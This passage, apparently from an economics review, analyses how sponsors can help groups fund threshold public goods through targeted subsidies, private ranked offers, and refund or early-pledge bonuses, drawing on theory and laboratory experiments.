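Contributors to an online campaign may decide in batches, because the site updates its total only periodically. Anwar and colleagues extend the model to groups whose members choose simultaneously and see only earlier groups' totals. Full contribution is still an equilibrium if the return is high enough. Both models show how hiding the order can prevent free riding by the last contributors. Neither has a threshold, so they don't show whether hiding the order would help contributors reach a minimum. In the four-developer example with rising increments, the developers already contribute in full when they know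 the order.

### Leadership or a cooperative group

Groups that begin generously often continue that way, but a generous start may only reflect what the members are like, rather than cause them to keep giving. This makes the experiment on unknown thresholds by Dannenberg and colleagues harder to interpret. They found that a group's contributions in the first of ten rounds were strongly correlated with its contributions in the other nine, at 0.72 when players knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds and 0.78 when they did not. The correlations for the group's first non-binding proposals were lower, at 0.58 and 0.24. Among groups that didn't know the probabilities, the most generous gave €14 in the first round and €118 overall, while the least generous gave €6 and €26.

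Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early contributions served as a credible commitment because they were costly. But the experimenters did not control how much each group gave early on, so lasting differences between groups could account for the whole relationship between early and later contributions. Six generous people would give a lot in every round even if they ignored one another. If groups simply kept giving at their opening rate, each extra euro in the first round would go with nine more over the rest of the game. The regression estimates of this increase are smaller, at about €4.50 across all conditions and €5.70 in the two with uncertain thresholds.

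When players knew the threshold, the correlation between groups' early and later contributions was −0.84. All the groups ended up giving almost the same total, so those that gave less at the start had to give more later.

Early contributions could still have influenced later ones, because even a selfish player's best choice sometimes depended on them. The possible thresholds were multiples of €20. Suppose a player had given nothing and the other five had given a total of €96 before the last round. Adding €4 would bring the group to €100 and raise the player's own expected payoff by about €0.70. If the others had given only €86, the same €4 would have left the group short of €100 and been wasted.

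Experiments that control what later contributors see provide better evidence of leadership. Bracha and colleagues changed only whether the second student could see the first contribution, and letting the student see it nearly doubled provision when the minimum was eight. In the Lancaster experiment, participants said what they would do in each situation they might face. Anwar and Georgalos could therefore compare the same people's responses to generous and ungenerous predecessors, so any difference can't be due to generous people ending up in generous groups. Among those who would see only the previous player's move, 54 percent chose to give if that player had kept the tokens and roughly 80 percent if that player had given them.

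People's dislike of being exploited may explain much of this. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) review earlier evidence and suggest that players want to give as much as others in their group, neither free riding nor letting others free ride on them. As further evidence, they describe experiments by Chen and Komorita in which one person's pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount. Players in those experiments pledged and gave as much as 73 percent of their money.

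An early contribution can shrink the remaining gap to the threshold, reassure people who want to match others, or suggest that the good is worth having. Money from any source can shrink the gap, but later contributors looking for evidence of the good's value will learn less from a developer that was paid to go first than from one that chose to spend its own money.

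## Targeted subsidies compared with uniform subsidies

Paying one developer to contribute can also change what the other developers expect. If they can see that the payment makes contributing worthwhile for that developer whatever anyone else does, they can count on its contribution and may need a smaller subsidy, or none. A uniform subsidy makes little use of this effect, because a sponsor that wants to be certain everyone contributes must set the amount high enough to persuade even a developer that expects to contribute alone.

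### Guaranteed participation

*Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) studies an organizer who wants people to join a project that becomes more attractive as others join. Suppose joining costs each of two firms 10, and each gains 4 if the other joins too. If the organizer pays each firm 6, both joining is an equilibrium, but so is neither joining. If the organizer instead pays one firm 10, that firm will join whatever the other does, and the other then needs only 6. This costs the organizer 4 more in total but makes both firms joining the only equilibrium.

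The method extends to larger groups. The organizer ranks the contributors and pays each one just enough to make joining worthwhile when everyone ranked earlier joins and nobody ranked later does. Economists call this "divide and conquer". The contributors can all decide at the same time, because each can reason through the ranking beforehand.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that when an organizer cannot steer people towards its preferred equilibrium, or cannot offer them different terms, the outcome depends on whether people become more or less eager to join as others do. Winter's 2004 model of teamwork, which Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009) summarize in *Treating Equals Unequally*, depends on the same distinction. The cheapest scheme that guarantees effort pays every team member a different amount, even if they are identical, when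 each additional member's effort adds more than the last, and pays them all the same when it adds less.

In the queue example, each of four developers can contribute at a cost of 1 to a good worth 3 to each of them. Suppose the sponsor ranks them A, B, C and D, can see who contributes, and pays for contributions directly. With rising increments, A's contribution would be worth only 0.3 to A if nobody else contributed, so A needs a payment of 0.7. B can count on A's contribution, which makes B's own worth 0.6 to B, so B needs 0.4. C needs 0.1, and D joins without payment.

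| Pattern | Worth of 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th contributions | Targeted payments to A, B, C, D | Targeted total | Uniform payment | Uniform total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of four | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rising increments | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Equal increments | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
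| Falling increments | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

In practice each payment must be slightly higher to break ties. With rising increments, any uniform payment below 0.7 leaves an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. With a known threshold of four, the targeted scheme reimburses A, B and C in full, so the sponsor pays for three of the four contributions and leaves D to make the fourth, much as it would with a large seed gift.

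With falling increments, all four developers, including A, need a payment of 0.7 if all are to contribute. The first contribution is worth more than it costs, but when all four contribute, any one of them can withdraw and lower the chance of provision by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.3. If the sponsor offered A, B, C and D payments of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, only C and D would contribute, and the chance of provision would be 70 percent.

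Targeting therefore saves money when a contribution becomes worth more to the contributor as more others contribute. In this example, a sponsor who wants to ensure that everyone contributes saves nothing by targeting if that value stays the same or falls.

Naming the developers also helps a sponsor that wants only some of them to contribute. With falling increments, payments of 0.4 to three named developers secure exactly three contributions and a 90 percent chance of provision. If the sponsor instead offers 0.4 to any developer that contributes, three accepting is still an equilibrium, but nothing determines which three. Developers that cannot coordinate would each contribute with a probability of about two-thirds, and the chance of provision would average about 80 percent.

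### Paying to change expectations

With rising increments, the sponsor needn't pay anything if every developer expects the others to contribute, because the fourth contribution is worth 1.2 and costs 1. The same is true when the threshold is known to be four. With equal or falling increments, even a developer that is certain the others will contribute does so only if someone pays it.

Bernstein and Winter favour the guarantee partly because, in experiments by Brandts and Cooper, doubts about whether others would participate kept even small groups in the worst equilibrium. But they also find that an organizer can pay less by making offers one at a time, if it trusts people to work out what those after them will do, which is why the queue of developers needed no subsidy.

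A sponsor that cannot afford a guarantee can still reduce how confident developers must be that others will contribute before they do so themselves. Suppose increments are rising, and each developer without a guarantee thinks the others in the same position will contribute independently, with equal probability. The table shows the lowest probability at which the developer will contribute. Under the targeted scheme, the sponsor spends its money on A first, then B, then C.

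| Total offered | Probability needed with targeting | Probability needed with equal payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 58% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 47% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 44% |
| 2.8 | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 0.7, the sponsor does better by dividing it equally than by guaranteeing A's contribution. Ranked payments work well only when the budget is enough to pay most of the contributors in the ranking.

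*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) makes a broader case for equal treatment. In its model, players regard every possible number of participating opponents as equally likely, and identical players receive identical subsidies. A developer with those beliefs would value its contribution at 0.75 on average under rising increments, so a payment of 0.25 would be enough to induce it to contribute. Paying all four developers would cost 1, less than the 1.2 for a targeted guarantee. The same payment to each developer would also be enough with a known threshold of four, where the targeted guarantee costs 3.

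Paying identical developers different amounts is therefore a way to insure against a bad equilibrium. The case for doing so doesn't require assuming that the worst equilibrium will arise. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, identifies a ranked scheme that is best under a wide class of pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium will arise, and applies it to public goods, among other cases.

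The targeted totals also assume that the sponsor can pay developers but not charge them. When increments are rising, D gains a net 0.2 from contributing. If the sponsor could charge D that amount, the net cost of the guarantee would fall to 1. With a known threshold of four, a charge of 2 would have the same result, but D would then pay a total of 3, three times the ordinary contribution, which few companies would accept.

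A small increase in the total subsidy can offset small doubts about whether the ranked developers will contribute. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing to contribute for reasons of its own, B and C would drop out at the original payments. Raising B's payment to 0.43 and C's to 0.16 would restore their incentives and increase the total offered from 1.2 to 1.29.

### How the range of thresholds changes the comparison

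Threshold uncertainty affects the choice between targeted and uniform subsidies because it determines whether increments rise, stay equal or fall. The five developers can each pay $3 million towards a testing facility worth $10 million to each of them. The next table gives the cost of guaranteeing all five payments when every threshold in the range is equally likely.

| Possible number of payments needed | Worth of each successive payment, $ million | Targeted total, $ million | Uniform total, $ million |
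|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 to 5 | 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 to 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 5 |

If the facility needs at least two payments, a developer that expects to be the only contributor gets nothing for its money, so a uniform guarantee has to reimburse everyone in full. If one payment might be enough, each developer has a 20 percent chance of being pivotal whatever the others do, and $1 million each is sufficient under either scheme. The cost of the uniform guarantee in this example therefore depends on the lowest possible threshold.

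In many real projects, the most likely threshold is probably in the middle of the range. Suppose that four developers, with the original cost of 1 and value of 3, face thresholds of one, two, three and four with probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent. Successive contributions are then worth 0.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3 to the developers who make them. A payment of 0.7 to A covers the shortfall on the first contribution. Two of the other three developers then gain by contributing, if the three can settle which one stays out, and the good has a 90 percent chance of being provided.

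To secure all four contributions, the sponsor must pay each developer 0.7, because each could withdraw a contribution worth only 0.3 to that developer. The sponsor would spend 2.1 more to raise the chance of provision from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth only 1.2 to the developers as a group. The sponsor might do better to pay for the first contribution and leave out the last.

### Whom to pay when contributors differ

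The order of the ranking doesn't matter when developers are identical. When they differ, Bernstein and Winter compare them in pairs. Suppose joining a project costs each of two developers 10. X gains 6 if Y joins, and Y gains 2 if X joins. Paying Y the full 10 and X the remaining 4 costs 14, while paying X the full 10 and Y the remaining 8 costs 18. The organizer should give the larger payment to Y, because X gains more from Y's participation than Y does from X's.

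The cost of a guarantee depends on how one-sided these benefits are. If each firm gained 4 from the other, the cheapest guarantee would cost 16. If X gained 8 and Y nothing, it would cost 12, which is also the total payment needed when both firms are already optimistic. For a given total benefit, a group with a few members whom everyone else wants to join is cheaper to assemble than one whose members are equally attractive to each other.

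A simple measure of popularity can produce the wrong ranking. In Bernstein and Winter's four-person example, the best scheme ranks first someone who brings less total benefit to the others than another member does. In each pair, the organizer should favour the person who gives the other more benefit than they receive, and a popular member may receive even more than they give. These comparisons sometimes form a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. The organizer must then accept the ranking whose inconsistencies cost least.

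The main model assumes that firms that stay out get none of the benefit. If outsiders got half of what members get, Y's participation would give X only 3 more as a member than as an outsider, and the cheapest guarantee would rise from 14 to 17. If outsiders benefited as much as members, each firm would need a subsidy of 10, and ranking the firms would save nothing. A facility open only to members may therefore gain more from targeting than one that benefits everyone.

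*Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) considers sponsors who cannot afford to buy anyone's participation outright. In its simplest example, a project succeeds only if two firms, X and Y, both invest. Suppose investing costs each firm 3, and success is worth 4 to X and 6 to Y. X then needs to be at least 75 percent sure that Y will invest, and Y needs to be at least 50 percent sure that X will. The paper uses a criterion called risk dominance, which predicts joint investment if these two percentages add up to no more than 100.

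The sponsor could bring the total down from 125 to 100 percent by paying X 1, paying Y 1.5, or paying each firm 0.6. The cheapest option is to pay only X, the firm that gains less from success. Y responds more strongly to better odds, so the sponsor can influence Y indirectly by making X more likely to invest. A full guarantee would cost 3.

In their larger model, a project succeeds if participation reaches an uncertain critical mass, and each player has a slightly different private estimate of what that is. When these estimates are very accurate, players invest if the required share of participation is below

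1 − the weighted average of c/b,

where c is the cost of investing and b is what an investor gains from success. If every player's cost is 30 percent of its benefit, the project succeeds when it needs less than 70 percent participation. The weights reflect how much each player's participation adds to the total.

Each dollar of subsidy raises that limit in proportion to the recipient's weight divided by its benefit. A sponsor should therefore favor participants that contribute a lot relative to what they gain from success. For example, a participant that would contribute twice the average amount and gain $20 million is a better target than one that would contribute the average amount and gain $12 million.

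The cost of investing doesn't affect who should receive the subsidy, and neither does the size of a group or how well informed its members are. Players who are already close to investing aren't necessarily the best ones to subsidize, because the players left without a subsidy might then be the ones least responsive to other people's investment.

Shopping malls follow a similar pattern. Department stores draw customers to the smaller shops around them but gain much less from those shops. Bernstein and Winter cite a study of American malls by Gould and colleagues, which found that these stores occupied over 58 percent of the space and paid 10 percent of the rent. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because large tenants may also get low rents by bargaining well.

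When non-members also benefit, b must be a member's gain from success minus a non-member's gain. If non-members benefit as much as members, b is zero, and nobody in the larger model would invest, because each player is too small to affect whether the project succeeds. That model is therefore a better guide to a facility that reserves most of its services for members than to one that publishes all its findings.

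A sponsor may not know which contributors are undecided. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, design a voluntary programme that attracts only people whose information makes them neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the project. Helping this small group also makes others more confident, and the programme costs less than a conventional guarantee.

### Equal pay through private offers

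The ranking schemes above depend on everyone knowing who has received what. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show that an organizer can sometimes do better with private offers that leave people unsure of their rank. Following Winter, they assume that the organizer cannot see who worked and can pay only if the project succeeds.

In their two-person example, a worker who makes an effort is certain to complete their task, and one who shirks completes it with some lower probability. The project succeeds only if both tasks are completed. If effort costs 1 and a shirker succeeds half the time, a worker needs a bonus of 2 when the other is certain to work, and 4 when the other is certain to shirk. With public offers, guaranteeing that both work costs 6 if one worker gets 4 and the other gets 2, compared with 8 if the bonuses are equal.

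Now suppose the organizer assigns the workers two consecutive numbers at random and tells each worker only their own. A worker with number 1 knows they have the lower number and gets a bonus of 4, which makes working worthwhile in any case. A worker with number 2 is equally likely to be paired with number 1, who will certainly work, or with number 3, so a bonus of about 2.67 is enough. Number 3 can then rely on number 2 in the same way, and so on up the sequence. If the sequence is long, both workers almost always receive about 2.67, and the guarantee costs about 5.33 in total.

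For identical workers, the best private scheme pays everyone the same. This costs less than unequal pay because a little reassurance lowers the bonus a pessimistic worker needs by much more than it lowers an optimistic worker's.

The same device would reduce the cost of guaranteed participation for the four developers with rising increments from 1.2 to about 1. A developer that is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth values its contribution at 0.75 and needs a subsidy of 0.25. The saving would be much larger if the sponsor could pay only for success. Public offers would then require bonuses of 7, 2, 0.33 and 0, or 9.33 in total, while private offers would require about 1 each, or 4 in total.

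Success bonuses are expensive because a developer that expects others to stay out doubts that it will receive the bonus. If the threshold were known to be four, no success bonus could persuade A to contribute alone, because success would be impossible. A sponsor that can observe contributions should therefore usually pay for them directly.

The terms would be hard to keep secret. Halac and colleagues show that secret offers lose their advantage over public ones if recipients can voluntarily prove their terms to each other. Developers in a consortium would have many opportunities to compare contracts, and a public funder might have to publish its grants.

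The organizer must also be able to commit to its random procedure. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and someone who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change their beliefs about what others were offered. If B cannot verify that A received a large payment, B has less reason to expect A to contribute.

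A sponsor can also avoid unequal pay by making each payment depend on how many others contribute. With rising increments, it could promise every developer slightly more than 0.7 if it contributes alone, 0.4 if one other joins, 0.1 if two others do, and nothing if all four contribute. Each developer then does best by contributing, whatever the others do, so all four contribute and the sponsor pays nothing. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a result of this kind by Novikov and Tsvetkov, in which arbitrarily small bonuses secure participation without unequal treatment. A refund bonus, which goes to pledgers only if the group misses the threshold, relies on a similar principle.

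The sponsor must be able to observe every contribution and have enough money to keep its promise if few people join. Bernstein and Winter report no sign of such contracts in data on more than 2,500 stores in 35 American malls, and suggest that the contracts may be too complicated. The contracts also cannot save money with falling increments, where each developer needs 0.7 even when all the others contribute.

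### Experiments on unequal rewards

People might refuse to cooperate with a scheme that pays them less than others for the same contribution. Goerg and colleagues tested this at the University of Bonn in 2007. Students in groups of three each decided whether to work on a joint project, at a cost of 90 points, and earned a fixed reward for every unit the project produced. In some groups, each student received 4 points per unit. In others, the experimenters randomly assigned one student 3 points, one 4 and one 5, so the total was the same.

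| Number working | Units produced, rising increments | Units produced, falling increments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |

With rising increments, a self-interested student needs a reward of 4.5 to work if no one else does, 3.6 if one other student does and about 2.6 if two do. Unequal rewards of 5, 4 and 3 therefore guarantee that everyone works. Equal rewards of 4 also allow an equilibrium in which everyone shirks.

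| Rewards | Increments | Predicted number working | Share who worked over six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Rising | 3 | 91.7% |
| 4, 4, 4 | Rising | 3 or 0 | 72.2% |
| 3, 4, 5 | Falling | 2 | 65.3% |

With rising increments, six of the 12 groups with unequal rewards had all three students work in every round, compared with three of the 11 groups with equal rewards. Students with unequal rewards were also more likely to expect both partners to work (83 percent, compared with 62 percent for equal rewards). This fits the explanation that unequal rewards help people predict each other's choices.

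The evidence that unequal pay works better is modest. The difference between 91.7 and 72.2 percent has a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. In the first round, the gap was only 10 percentage points and could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence that increments matter is much stronger. Students with the lowest reward worked 89 percent of the time when increments rose and 22 percent when they fell.

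Resentment over unequal rewards had surprisingly little effect. Goerg and colleagues calculated that even a mild dislike of earning less than others could undo the unequal scheme, and a separate test showed that the students cared about equality. Yet with rising increments, the students with the lowest reward worked 89 percent of the time, almost as often as those with the highest, who worked 97 percent of the time. In the first round, 42 percent of the better-paid students wrongly expected the worst-paid one to shirk. A ranked scheme depends on people trusting each other to contribute, so this mistaken expectation could do as much harm as actual resentment.

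A company might object more strongly than a student who drew a low reward at random and earned about €7 for the session. It might suspect favouritism or worry that the subsidy would help a competitor. But the sponsor could point out that a developer who gets no subsidy still gains. In the four-developer example with rising increments, A ends up with 2.7 and D with 2, and both would get nothing if nobody contributed. The gap was proportionally larger in Bonn, where the best-paid student earned almost twice as much as the worst-paid when all three worked.

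No experiment appears to compare targeted and uniform subsidies under an uncertain threshold. The Bonn students knew exactly how much each additional worker would produce, and the experimenters didn't test equal rewards with falling increments. McBride's game would be easy to adapt for this comparison. Suppose five students can each give a token towards a good worth six tokens to each of them, and the threshold is equally likely to be three, four or five. Subsidising two named students with one token each would guarantee that all five contribute, but if the same two tokens were split equally among all five, nobody contributing would still be an equilibrium.

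## Refund guarantees and bonuses for early pledges

A sponsor can promise money that it will owe only if the group raises too little. If the promise persuades enough people to pledge, the group meets its target and the sponsor pays nothing.

### What a refund leaves unsolved

A refund removes the fear of wasting a contribution but not the temptation to free ride. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. The mayor promises that work will start only if enough people turn up, so nobody can waste effort. But in Tabarrok's figures, a resident still gets 950 from a dike built by others and only 900 from one they helped build.

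The mayor could remove that temptation with a minimum-participation clause that covers the whole town. Everyone helping is then an equilibrium. But a resident who expects at least one other to refuse gains nothing by signing, so there are also equilibria without a dike. In a town of 25, only one of the more than 33 million equilibria produces a dike. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects others to refuse has reason to stay at home.

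### A contract that pays when it fails

Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if too few others did. Suppose the testing facility is still worth $10 million to each of the five developers but needs all five payments of $3 million. An organizer offers every developer the same contract. If all five sign, each pays $3 million and the organizer builds the facility. If anyone refuses, those who signed pay nothing and receive $0.5 million each. The table shows one developer's gain in millions of dollars.

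| | At least one other refuses | All four others sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.5 | 7 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. All five developers sign, and the organizer owes no bonus because nobody refused. Tabarrok compares this with a guarantee on bank deposits, which costs nothing if it stops depositors from panicking. In theory, even a tiny bonus is enough, as long as it makes up for the effort of signing.

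If the developers instead had to pay up front and lost their money when the facility failed, a sponsor would have to spend $12 million on targeted subsidies or $15 million on uniform ones to guarantee all five payments. The contract offers every developer the same terms and should cost the sponsor nothing, because the organizer collects binding pledges before spending anything, so no developer risks its money on the others' decisions.

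The result is weaker if the facility needs only four payments and the contract takes effect with four signatures, because one developer can still free ride. The bonus still rules out the equilibria in which the contract fails, since a developer that expects failure would sign to collect the bonus. Exactly four developers therefore sign in every equilibrium where developers don't randomize.

If the developers randomize over whether to sign, the bonus has little effect. In the equilibrium where all of them might sign, the facility opens about 92 percent of the time with a refund alone, and about 93 percent with a bonus of $3 million, which is as large as the pledge. The organizer could do better by requiring all five signatures at a lower price, or by giving only the developers that signed access to the facility. In the second case, signing is each developer's best choice whatever the others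 do, regardless of the minimum number of signatures.

The organizer must also know that the good is worth more than its price to everyone whose signature it needs. If each person's value is instead equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1, the organizer does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, corrects Tabarrok's estimate of what such a contract can raise. The amount grows only with the square root of the number of people, because each person's signature becomes less likely to decide the outcome as the group grows. On average, five people would provide about $0.47 for a good worth $2.50 to them in total, while 10,000 people would provide about $20 for a good worth $5,000. This shortfall is a serious problem for mass appeals but a smaller one for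 contracts among a few companies.

A commenter on the post, citing a paper they co-authored, adds that Tabarrok's contract is no more profitable than a standard one with the same parameters. The bonus can still be useful, since its main purpose is to remove equilibria in which people hold back because they expect others to do the same. A comparison of the best equilibria doesn't include those.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

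*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) extends the idea to contributions of any size. If the total falls short of the target, contributors get their money back plus a bonus proportional to what they pledged. Anyone who expects the campaign to fail would then want to pledge more to collect a larger bonus, which pushes the total up until it reaches the target.

The size of the bonus also limits how unequal the contributions can be. Suppose the total exactly meets the target, and one contributor values the good at v and has pledged g. By pledging slightly less, they could make the campaign fail and collect a bonus of almost rg, where r is the bonus rate. They prefer success only if

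v − g ≥ rg, or g ≤ v/(1 + r).

With a 20 percent bonus, no developer will pay more than about $8.3 million toward the $12 million facility, and a 100 percent bonus lowers that limit to $5 million. Summing the condition over all contributors shows that the total bonus at the target, rC, cannot exceed V − C, where V is the good's total value and C is the target. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) also state that the bonus pool must not exceed the good's net value.

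Zubrickas's earlier working paper, *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, shows that at exactly that limit the equilibrium is unique, so only one division of the cost remains. If one developer valued the facility at $30 million and the other four at $5 million each, the first would pay $7.2 million and the others $1.2 million each, or 24 percent of what the facility is worth to each of them. This would settle the argument over fair shares, but the organizer would have to promise about $38 million in bonuses for a $12 million facility. The organizer would also need to know the facility's total value to the developers, because if the bonus were set too high, at least one developer would prefer the campaign to fail.

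### Laboratory tests

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first experiment on refund bonuses, in which everyone pledged at the same time. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, they report that people responded to the bonuses in the predicted direction, but deviated systematically from the predictions. The deviations fit a model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better option.

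*Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2023) tested a fixed payment to people who had pledged at least a set price if the group failed to provide the good. In theory, this payment removes every equilibrium in which the good isn't provided. In the laboratory, it made provision more frequent and raised total contributions, but some groups still failed. Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to poor coordination, which can prevent provision even when it is the only equilibrium outcome.

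Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners of separate assets decided whether to sell. A joint sale went through only if enough of them agreed, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one and made 35 percent more sales.

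### Paying only for early pledges

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, compared a bonus for all pledges with one for early pledges only. Students at Purdue University worked in groups of ten. Each campaign lasted two minutes and had a known target of 300 experimental dollars (50 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar). If the group reached the target, each student received a private value between 20 and 100. Students could pledge as often as they liked and saw the running total, but they could not withdraw a pledge. They got all their pledges back if the campaign failed.

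| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Total at halfway | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 164 | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 165 | 29 | 21.4 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 234 | 50 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. Their success rates differed by 6.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Eight of the 13 groups with the bonus for all pledges came from an earlier experiment, so the experimenters did not assign groups to the two bonuses entirely at random.

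The evidence for the saving is much stronger. The early bonus cost 40 percent less per campaign, a highly significant difference. About two-thirds of the saving arose because fewer pledges qualified for the bonus when a campaign failed, and the rest because fewer campaigns failed.

Cason and colleagues expected early pledges to matter because many people cooperate only if others do. They prove that if people respond only to the sums still at stake, early pledges don't change the chance of success. An early pledge brings the target closer for everyone else, but the person who made it has less to gain from pledging again. Among campaigns without a bonus, successful ones had raised an average of 209 by halfway, compared with 129 for failed ones. People were also less likely to pledge in the second minute if others had pledged little in the first.

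Early money seems to explain only part of the improvement in the success rate. The bonus for all pledges raised the success rate by 17 points, even though it left the halfway total almost unchanged. The early bonus added about 70 to the halfway total, but its success rate was only 6.5 points higher than that of the bonus for all pledges. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a bonus at all.

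Limiting the bonus to early pledges did bring campaigns close to their goal sooner. Cason and colleagues recorded when each campaign first reached the point where one person would gain by covering the whole remaining gap. With a bonus for all pledges, 94 percent of campaigns reached that point, compared with 65 percent without a bonus. But the median campaign got there only ten seconds before the end, and about a third of those that reached it failed. With the early bonus, 89 percent reached it, typically with about a minute left, and a quarter of those failed.

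The estimated benefit of having any bonus may be somewhat too high. Students always had two campaigns to choose from, with different bonus terms, so every campaign without a bonus competed with one that had a bonus. Students were more likely to make their first pledge to a campaign with an early bonus than to one with no bonus, which may have drawn money away from the campaigns without bonuses. The other campaign's terms usually had no significant effect in the regressions, but the experiment never paired two campaigns without bonuses.

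### Early by the clock or early in the queue

Anyone could earn the early bonus by pledging in the first minute. A sponsor could instead reward only a fixed number of early contributors, which is closer to a targeted subsidy. Cason and colleagues tested this in smaller trials, with four groups of ten for each design and a flat bonus of 6.

| Who qualified for the bonus | Campaigns funded | Average bonus cost per campaign |
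|---|---|---|
| Everyone who pledged at least 30 | 63% | 15.2 |
| The first five to pledge at least 30 | 48% | 15.5 |
| The first five to pledge at least 50 | 56% | 9.5 |

Limiting the bonus to the first five people who pledged 30 saved no money, because more campaigns failed, and it produced significantly less of the possible gain from the projects than offering the same bonus to everyone. Five pledges of 30 cover only half the target of 300, and the other five people then have no bonus to gain, so pledging can stop too soon in equilibrium. Failed campaigns under this rule still missed the target by only 41 on average, so the students didn't simply stop. With a qualifying pledge of 50, the first five could cover 250 of the 300, and the success rate was higher.

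These results are direct evidence on incentives for early contributors, and they favour a deadline that everyone can meet over a fixed number of places. For example, a consortium could offer a bonus to every developer that signs by March, rather than only to the first two. The evidence against limited places is preliminary because there were only four groups per design. It also concerns bonuses that people receive only after a failure, so it is weak evidence about paying a named developer in advance.

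Smaller bonuses worked less well. The success rate was 49 percent with an early bonus of 10 percent rather than 20, and 50 percent with a flat bonus for everyone of 3 rather than 6. But in a laboratory study of goods that come in several units, Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) found the largest improvement with a medium payment.

Every project in the Purdue experiment was worth funding, because the students' combined value was never below 469 and the target was 300. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether bonuses help people reject bad projects. The stakes were also small, since a 20 percent bonus on a pledge of 30 was worth 12 US cents. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok still bases the case for refund bonuses on laboratory work.

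### When nobody knows the threshold

A refund requires someone to decide that the campaign has failed while there is still money to return. If the true threshold becomes clear only after the builders have spent the money, nobody can make that decision in time. The contract must therefore state a funding target and base both the refund and the bonus on it. Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods whose efficient size people can estimate beforehand, such as a bridge or a lighthouse.

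When the contract states a target, the bonus protects the group against too few pledges, but not against a target that is too low. In the earlier example, where the testing facility is equally likely to need two, three, four or five payments, a contract that requires four signatures still leaves a one-in-four chance that the facility won't open.

A target of two is worse for the organizer, because the facility would be so unlikely to open that no developer would want the contract to succeed. One developer signs to collect the bonus, the others stay out, and the organizer has to pay the bonus. A refund without a bonus would also have failed, but the organizer would have paid nothing.

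An organizer could promise to return the money if four payments turned out to be too few, but this would be a much larger commitment than a refund bonus. It would have a 25% chance of having to repay $12 million, an expected cost of $3 million. By then it would have spent the original payments on construction, so someone with separate funds would have to provide the insurance.

The problem is easier if the organizer can learn the requirement after collecting pledges but before spending them, for example by asking builders for binding quotes. Each of the five developers could pledge up to $3 million, and the organizer could then charge them only enough to cover the quote. If the quote were $6 million, each developer would pay $1.2 million. This would save the $4.5 million that a fixed target of $15 million wastes on average.

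The students at Purdue knew that reaching 300 would secure the project, so their behaviour is evidence about how bonuses help a group reach a stated target. People might pledge less readily towards a target that could prove too low, since reaching it would be worth less to them.

### Who bears the risk

The organizer pays the bonuses if the contract fails, and it can fail for reasons that no bonus can remove. If each of the five developers again has a 10 percent chance of being unable to sign, a contract that needs all five fails 41 percent of the time. With a bonus of $0.5 million per signature, the organizer would pay about $0.8 million on average, and at most $2 million. A bonus of $0.1 million would cut the average cost to about $0.15 million, if the developers' boards still found it worth their attention.

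A fundraiser can recover some of this cost by setting the target above the project's actual cost. In the Purdue experiment, with a target of 300 and a project cost of 273, the fundraiser would have kept an average of 15.4 per campaign without a bonus, 16.4 with the early bonus and 3.1 with the bonus for all pledges, so the early bonus would have roughly paid for itself. If the project had cost only 250, the averages would have been 25.4, 31.8 and 17.0.

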